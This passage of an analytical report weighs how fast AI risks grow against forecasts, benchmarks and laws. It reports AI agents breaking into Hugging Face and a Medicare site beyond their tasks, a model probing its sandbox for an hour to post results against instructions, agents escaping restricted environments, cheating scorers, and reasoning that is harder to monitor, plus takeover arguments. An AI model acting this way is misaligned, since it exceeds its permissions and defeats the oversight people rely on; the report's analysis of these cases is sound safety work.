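The Medicare case is weaker evidence of ability, because the agent broke into a single statistics website and OpenAI found no evidence that it had gained lasting access. The case raises more concern about whether agents stay within limits, because this one was assigned ordinary research and was not told to look for security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend".

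Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, draws a much more alarming conclusion from the Hugging Face investigation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months.

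That is a personal judgement based largely on one incident. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people, and investigators did not see them find a general way to fool it. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model themselves and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records. Her comparison with earlier cheating is still worth taking seriously, because the known cases had typically involved a single agent altering a test or looking up an answer.

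### Contrary evidence from biology

Making a dangerous virus takes physical skill as well as information. A failed attempt can waste weeks of work, so an attacker can't retry as easily as when breaking into a computer network. The main experiment on whether AI helps beginners with this kind of lab work found no clear benefit.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some participants could use AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

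These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a decrease of nine percentage points to an increase of six, and an increase of six points would nearly double the rate. The trial is good evidence that these mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about newer models or people who already have some training.

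By contrast, AISI's own studies found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI tested the plans' feasibility in a laboratory. The finding comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which also covers cyber and chemistry.

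Both results can be right, because writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out. Toner's example of her husband's chemistry experiments illustrates the same distinction. If practical skill is the remaining obstacle, improvements in written advice may help only a little until models can watch people work and correct their mistakes. The obstacle could then shrink rather quickly, as other bottlenecks have.

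### How soon others can use the same abilities

Toner's adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability, is hard to measure. A common substitute is the time open-weight models take to catch up with the leading closed models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and once they have, they can remove its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw access.

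Epoch AI puts this lag at about four months for overall ability. On cyber tasks, AISI estimates four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. If the newer estimate held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would have been due between August and November 2026.

The open-weight lag is only the later part of the buffer:

adaptation buffer = time from clear forecast to first capable model + open-weight lag

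The first part can be negative, because the warning may come after the model's release. AISI had not expected any 2026 model to solve Zero Energy, so its clear warning came on 1 December, about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release in September. If open-weight models match Astra four to seven months after its release, they will do so between January and April 2027. Defenders who began preparing on 1 December would then have one to four months. These dates are illustrative, because open-weight models' lag on short cyber tasks may differ from their lag on a whole network attack.

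Dangerous abilities can also spread before an open-weight model catches up. Attackers may get around the safeguards on a commercial model, steal a private one, or add better software to an older open-weight one. But they may need time to obtain enough computing power and learn to use the model, which would delay the harm.

The open-weight lag gives no protection when a developer's own agents cause the harm. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was available only inside OpenAI. Hugging Face could not have used the months before a public release to prepare, because the attack came first.

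### What defenders did with the time

There is more evidence of advice and plans than of finished defences. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Its advice included finding and fixing weaknesses within hours rather than days, disconnecting old systems that organisations can't protect and practising recovery from an attack. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, Infosecurity Magazine reports, but organisations now needed to follow it more urgently.

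Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, fell far short of that standard. It took five days to confirm the reported weakness and take the site offline, even though OpenAI had told it what to look for. Larger projects take longer, and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, may need five years to build a national cyber defence system that uses AI, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. On AISI's estimate of the lag, about nine new attacking abilities could appear in leading models and spread to open-weight models one after another in that period, even if each took seven months to spread.

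Attackers are already using AI. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from using AI to write a convincing email to having it carry out the whole attack. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack left some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions unavailable for days.

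AISI says defenders have also reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws, although finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed. Toner thinks defenders can sometimes use the newest models against attackers who have older ones, but she treats this as only one part of preparing. This approach works best if defenders get the new models first and have the staff to act on what they find.

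Hugging Face had trouble getting that kind of help during its own investigation because safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish its investigators from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to reconstruct about 17,600 events on its own computers. In this case, the spread of open-weight models helped a defender. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders.

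## How well forecasters, evaluators and safety researchers have kept up

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, but two did. Experts who misjudge the pace of AI this badly can lose much of the time they have to prepare. We can check how well they are learning by comparing old forecasts with results, measuring how long tests of AI ability stay usable, and testing whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

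### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. It also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the institute asked respondents when AGI would exist, as described in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

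Under the strict definition used, AGI would have to do at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their peers, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they would expect this to happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

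The experts' estimate of 2050 for AGI is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. Neither date is a good guide to when AI will become dangerous, because a system that could break into any computer network but couldn't plan a wedding would not meet the definition of AGI.

Nobody can check these AGI forecasts for years, but the institute also asked about METR's 80% time horizon.

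| Group | Longest 80% horizon expected by the end of 2026 | Year expected for an eight-hour 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That horizon passed the public's forecast for the whole year and came within half an hour of the other two forecasts, with more than seven months left.

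The longer forecasts also look slow. Growth from 1.5 hours to eight by 2030 implies that the horizon doubles about every year and a half to two years, whereas recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months. Experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, and one model is not much evidence against a slowdown.

Panelists' views of AI's likely impact have changed only slightly. The institute asked them in mid-2025 and again in this survey to rate that impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity rates 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

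The wording of the questions has also caused trouble. An earlier LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still answer 20% for rapid, because they expected a fifth of the panel to call it that, so the answers were not probabilities of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), objected that even the "slow" scenario came close to AGI by 2030. The 2026 AGI question asks for a probability, which avoids the first problem, but the answer still depends on what panelists will call AGI.

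### A scenario that was too fast

The AI Futures Project instead expected faster progress than occurred. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included many specific predictions. In early 2026 the group graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the quantities it had predicted were advancing at roughly 65% of the expected pace.

At that pace, a development the scenario placed 21 months after publication would take about 32 months. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. According to the version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong, at the slower pace this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects the transition to take longer still, because it thinks computing power and research staff will grow more slowly.

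The 65% figure depends on how one averages the results. Averages across categories of prediction range from 58% to 66%. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, although the AI Futures Project considers this a worse measure. The group was assessing its own forecasts, but it did identify a specific mistake. In a reply to a reader, it said it had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, because it published before a METR study found that AI was slowing them down. Its estimate for late 2025 was more accurate.

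By August 2026 the forecast's expected dates had moved slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecast's main milestone is now the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

Prominent forecasters have erred in both directions, so planners cannot correct for this by moving every date earlier or later. But preparing too late could do more harm than preparing too early. A government that prepares for 2027 when it had until 2029 has spent money early and perhaps lost some credibility, whereas one that prepares for 2030 may have no defence if it needs one in 2027.

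### Coding tests that wore out

Forecasters also depend on tests that keep measuring the same ability as AI improves. For about a year and a half, AI companies used SWE-bench Verified to track progress in programming. Each task gives a model a real bug report and the code from before the fix. The model must then write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier collection and keeping 500 that seemed fair.

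By early 2026, progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified appeared to be slowing, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. For example, one test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so it would reject correct fixes that used any other name.

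That percentage amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%. The best models were already near that limit, so the apparent slowdown was weak evidence of whether they were still getting better at programming.

Other errors pushed scores up. Every leading model that OpenAI tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one task and its fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Users of the test had no simple way to tell how far the upward and downward errors cancelled out.

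OpenAI stopped reporting the scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The next day someone posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on LessWrong. A commenter who had audited the whole set reported that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI later did its own audit and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

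The top score is itself suspicious. OpenAI's automated review classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, including 4.1% whose tests were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. If models could not solve the other broken tasks legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 77%. Models may have guessed some of the missing requirements from the surrounding code. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

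Losing a test like this can shorten the warning of a dangerous ability. Suppose an ability will become dangerous in 24 months, and a good test would show it crossing an agreed warning level in six months, leaving 18 months to prepare. If evaluators have to abandon the test after one month and need nine months to build a replacement, the warning comes after ten months and leaves only 14. Evaluators also can't tell how fast the ability is growing until they have tested several models on the new test, because it has no earlier scores for comparison.

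A faulty test can do more damage than no test if people trust it. OpenAI uses evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, and warns that faulty ones can misrepresent the case for safety. When a score stops rising because the remaining problems are broken, it looks the same as when models have stopped improving.

The problem extends beyond coding. METR has run short of sufficiently long tasks, and Epoch has had to correct FrontierMath. AI makes some repairs easier. OpenAI's agents examined code, ran tests and reviewed failed attempts much more thoroughly than was previously practical for people at that scale. But OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for AI, which is likely to take longer than collecting old bug reports.

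### Learning by releasing systems gradually

Evaluators can't anticipate everything a model will do, so AI companies also learn from use. OpenAI once thought of AGI as a sudden leap and treated early models with great caution, initially withholding GPT-2 over fears of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. The company argues that releasing them gradually gives society time to adapt and shows how each system fails, which helps make the next one safer. However, it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

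OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a detailed example of such learning. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. On one task, they told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public project it was working on had instructions to submit results to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its isolated environment was supposed to prevent this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up when the environment blocked them.

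OpenAI's tests had not predicted this kind of persistence. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions during long jobs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something a user would never approve. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

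Gradual release worked as intended in this case. But OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, the same day it worked out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents had been taking a cyber test rather than being used by staff for ordinary work. OpenAI had learned that a persistent model could escape its isolated environment, but had not applied that lesson well enough in every setting to prevent the attack.

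### Will the lessons still hold?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the most important lessons may fail exactly when people need them. They also make this argument in an online supplement, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before AI could kill everyone, when researchers can observe failures and correct them, from the time after, when a single failure could be fatal. Researchers therefore have to develop safety methods on systems that cannot take over and then rely on those methods for systems that can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by giving him pretend power over a town. He might behave well because the townspeople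 could still overpower him, so the test would reveal little about what he would do with a real army.

This is an argument about distribution shift, applied to safety methods instead of an AI system's skills. More pasture photographs would not have revealed that the cow-recognition program would fail on a beach. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI system's getting a real opportunity to take over is a change like the move from pasture to beach, and that researchers cannot recreate it convincingly in a laboratory.

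If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues in *What if AI is developed only slowly* that slow progress is not enough, because AI would keep improving and gaining power while people could not improve indefinitely to keep up. Its *Will there be warning shots?* predicts that people would get used to gradual warnings. An AI's first attempt to escape might make the news, but a slightly more competent attempt later would seem like an old story. Its *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* adds that even people who took the warnings seriously might not know how to fix the problem.

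In the LessWrong discussion, one safety researcher replied that there will be many small steps between today's models and one that could take over, and that companies will give each generation somewhat more responsibility, as an employee might move from intern to manager. A model with hidden aims would have to conceal them perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at other work. The researcher considers that very unlikely and expects increasingly serious visible failures before any takeover. People might still explain those failures away and miss every chance to act on them.

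Others objected that researchers who train away every deceptive act they detect can't tell whether the model is now honest or still deceptive in ways they can't detect. They would find out only when the model had a real chance to take over, and they could not repeat that test.

The two sides are right about different kinds of failure. Gradual use should reveal models that ignore instructions because they are too determined to finish a task, as OpenAI's experience shows. It is much less likely to reveal a system that behaves well only because misbehaviour would not yet succeed. Nobody has shown that future systems will behave this way, but no test on a system too weak to take over can fully rule it out. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that, on existing evidence, making AI safe could still be as hard as the Apollo programme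 was.

Even so, extra time could be valuable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Problem* estimated that three years of working with nearly human-level AI before superintelligence arrived would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. This is only a personal judgement, but Yudkowsky and Soares' argument about slow development leaves out the possibility that people could use AI itself to do safety research during those years.

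### Automated safety researchers

Some evidence already suggests that AI can speed up this research. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents looked for ways to train a model well without giving it the correct answers. On one dataset, they recovered 97% of the performance that would otherwise have been lost, for about $18,000.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems, with ten known failures including deception, invented facts, privacy violations and flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that made a small open-weight model behave better. The agents read earlier research, shared results and tested one idea after another. Each test allowed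 about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark therefore got no credit overall, however well it did on the others.

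The methods largely worked beyond the benchmarks the agents were optimising for. For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced almost all the failures in simulated conversations. Agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find a method that generalised, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered. These results support the view that some safety lessons carry over, at least between tests of the same failure and between models of somewhat different sizes.

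Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' best method was also picked from roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is probably luck.

In a further experiment, a weaker model helped train a stronger one, which is closer to what people would need to do if AI surpassed them. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version. But the early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The experiment therefore provides little evidence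 about whether people or weak AI systems could train a vastly more capable model.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might give it a higher score. They excluded these cases from the results, but acknowledge that the agents did little to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues also worry that safety research may fall behind as the problems get harder. An agent can do at most 96 half-hour training runs in 48 hours. If a failure appears only when a model works for two days, the agent can test only one idea in that time. Capabilities research would then progress faster than safety research wherever a computer could score its results more quickly.

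Known failures with good tests are also the easiest for AI agents to work on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that important parts of safety research lack a clear test of success and are hard for people to check. Even without intending to deceive anyone, AI agents could produce convincing work with a serious mistake that neither they nor their human reviewers noticed. People would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder version of this problem from experience. On tasks that are hard to check, current models often seem to be making good progress until someone looks more closely, and using another copy of the model as a reviewer only partly helps.

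### Written reasoning that reveals less

One way to catch hidden mistakes or bad intentions is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In mid-2025, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and other researchers called this safeguard valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

Their concern proved justified just over a year later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that the model's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to mention things that would reveal misbehaviour. Much of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection, so it does not show that Astra normally hides its intentions.

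Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's other safety measures. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitors may have missed more of its misbehaviour. The first explanation is more plausible, because Astra also took fewer harmful actions in OpenAI's tests of web browsing and office work. Still, if written reasoning keeps becoming less informative, safety researchers will find it harder to distinguish better behaviour from poorer detection.

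This case gives some support to both sides of the argument about whether lessons carry over. OpenAI noticed the problem in a model that had not caused a catastrophe, which is how gradual development is meant to work. But a safety method that was useful on earlier models worked less well on a more capable one. The researchers had predicted this weakness more than a year in advance, and OpenAI still had no full replacement ready. It extended its monitoring and said that researchers needed to develop ways of checking models without relying on their written reasoning.

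Competition could make models' reasoning harder to follow. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's reported use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of a network repeatedly so that a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

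## How fast laws and company rules have moved

An industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, like the one Kokotajlo wants, could come from a law or from an agreement among companies. AI laws have taken from one year to more than five to become enforceable. Companies have stopped training within days of an incident, but they decide when to start again.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

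David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

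Collingridge's main remedy was to make choices that are easy to reverse, rather than to predict better, so that mistakes do little harm and people can correct them quickly. For example, a hospital that tries out an AI system while keeping its trained staff can go back to the old method if the system fails.

Legal scholars call a related difficulty the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued that it arises because lawmakers tend to write rules for the technology of their own day, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower.

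A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not necessarily Collingridge's dilemma, because it might only pass the wrong law sooner. The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is much the same as Collingridge's dilemma, applied to AI.

### From proposal to enforcement

This table counts the months from a law's first formal proposal to the date when authorities can enforce its main duties.

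| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Enforceable | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | After November 2025 | 2026 | December 2026 | About 12 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
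| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Colorado's AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | Never | – |
| US FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not yet | – | – |

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models like GPT-6 Astra. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

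The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. The EU took eight months to delay duties that it had spent more than three years writing.

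The EU can also add rules quickly. Lawmakers used the same amendment to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban was not in the Commission's original draft, but it began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Collingridge's dilemma hardly arose here, because the harm was already obvious and few legitimate businesses depended on the apps.

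California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and developers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California's law looks fast partly because legislators had already spent 2024 on a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill, California took 23 months, about as long as New York.

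Colorado passed its law in about five weeks, faster than any other in the table, but companies never had to comply with it. The state postponed the law, then replaced it on 14 May 2026 with one that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

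### How far AI moved while the EU legislated

To compare the speed of law and AI, the two columns on the right show how many times METR's time horizon would have doubled between a law's proposal and its enforcement, using doubling-time estimates of seven months and four months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time.

| EU rules | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
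|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 63 | 9 | 16 |
| High-risk uses, first group | 79 | 11 | 20 |
| High-risk uses, second group | 87 | 12 | 22 |

Nine doublings make the horizon about 500 times as long, and 16 make it about 65,000 times as long. The second figure is too high for the period up to August 2026, because the faster pace began only around 2024. If the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that, it would have doubled about 12 times, growing roughly 5,000-fold. The available measurements fit this estimate. The horizon doubled at least eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, which is about what the combined rate implies.

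This comparison makes the EU look slower in some respects than it was. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. EU governments added some in their negotiating position of December 2022. The delay from then was 44 months, or six to 11 doublings. The rules also affected companies before the Commission could enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

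A law can also stay useful as the horizon doubles. A duty to report serious incidents is at least as useful for a model that can work for 16 hours as for one that can work for ten minutes. Numerical limits become outdated much faster. The EU Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but better algorithms will let developers reach the same ability with fewer. The Commission can revise that threshold without a new law, so setting it is the kind of reversible decision Collingridge favoured.

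The time horizon measures success at software tasks, not the harm that AI does or the generalisation gap as a whole, so sixteen doublings would not measure how much European law needed to change. The count does show that nobody drafting the Act in 2021 could have known what kind of system regulators would face when enforcement began.

### What the EU has done with its new powers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. So once a regulator has staff and legal powers, it can act much faster than the legislature that created it.

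On 6 November, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Reporting deadlines do little to uncover incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

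It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Some legal experts think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official said that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal battles over the Act. The dispute matters because an internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If the narrower interpretation is right, even immediate enforcement would leave out some of the most capable systems.

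### Congress and the states

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on advanced AI, and much of the debate in Washington has been about whether to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It also reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 setting up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and that the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026.

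States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA, a technology trade group. CCIA wants a single set of national rules, so it has a reason to make the number look large. Most of the bills probably have little to do with the most capable models.

The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, but that her Republican co-author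 had not agreed to the changes.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But the president is still a Republican, so the scope and timing of any law remain uncertain (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

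How long Congress should block state rules, if at all, also depends on how fast AI advances. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised a proposed three-year block by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In three years, METR's time horizon would double five times at the slower rate and nine times at the faster one. Fiefia withdrew a Utah bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it.

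### Pauses, promises and talks

Companies and heads of government responded to the incidents of summer 2026 much faster than legislatures did.

| Response | Date in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Announced 18 August | The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and riskier training | Described 31 August | The training pause lasted several weeks |
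| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | About 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
| The US and China agreed to hold talks on AI | 25 September | Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December |
| Six companies signed a White House accord | 29 September | The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December |

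OpenAI paused training and moved resources to safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The September pause followed a new incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% in 11 days. The pause gave the rest of society at most 11 more days to prepare for OpenAI's next model.

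The pause was more useful for repairs. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they escaped through previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

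The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also delayed public access to a more advanced model by about two months at most. Reuters reported that Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and the next version was available by early December.

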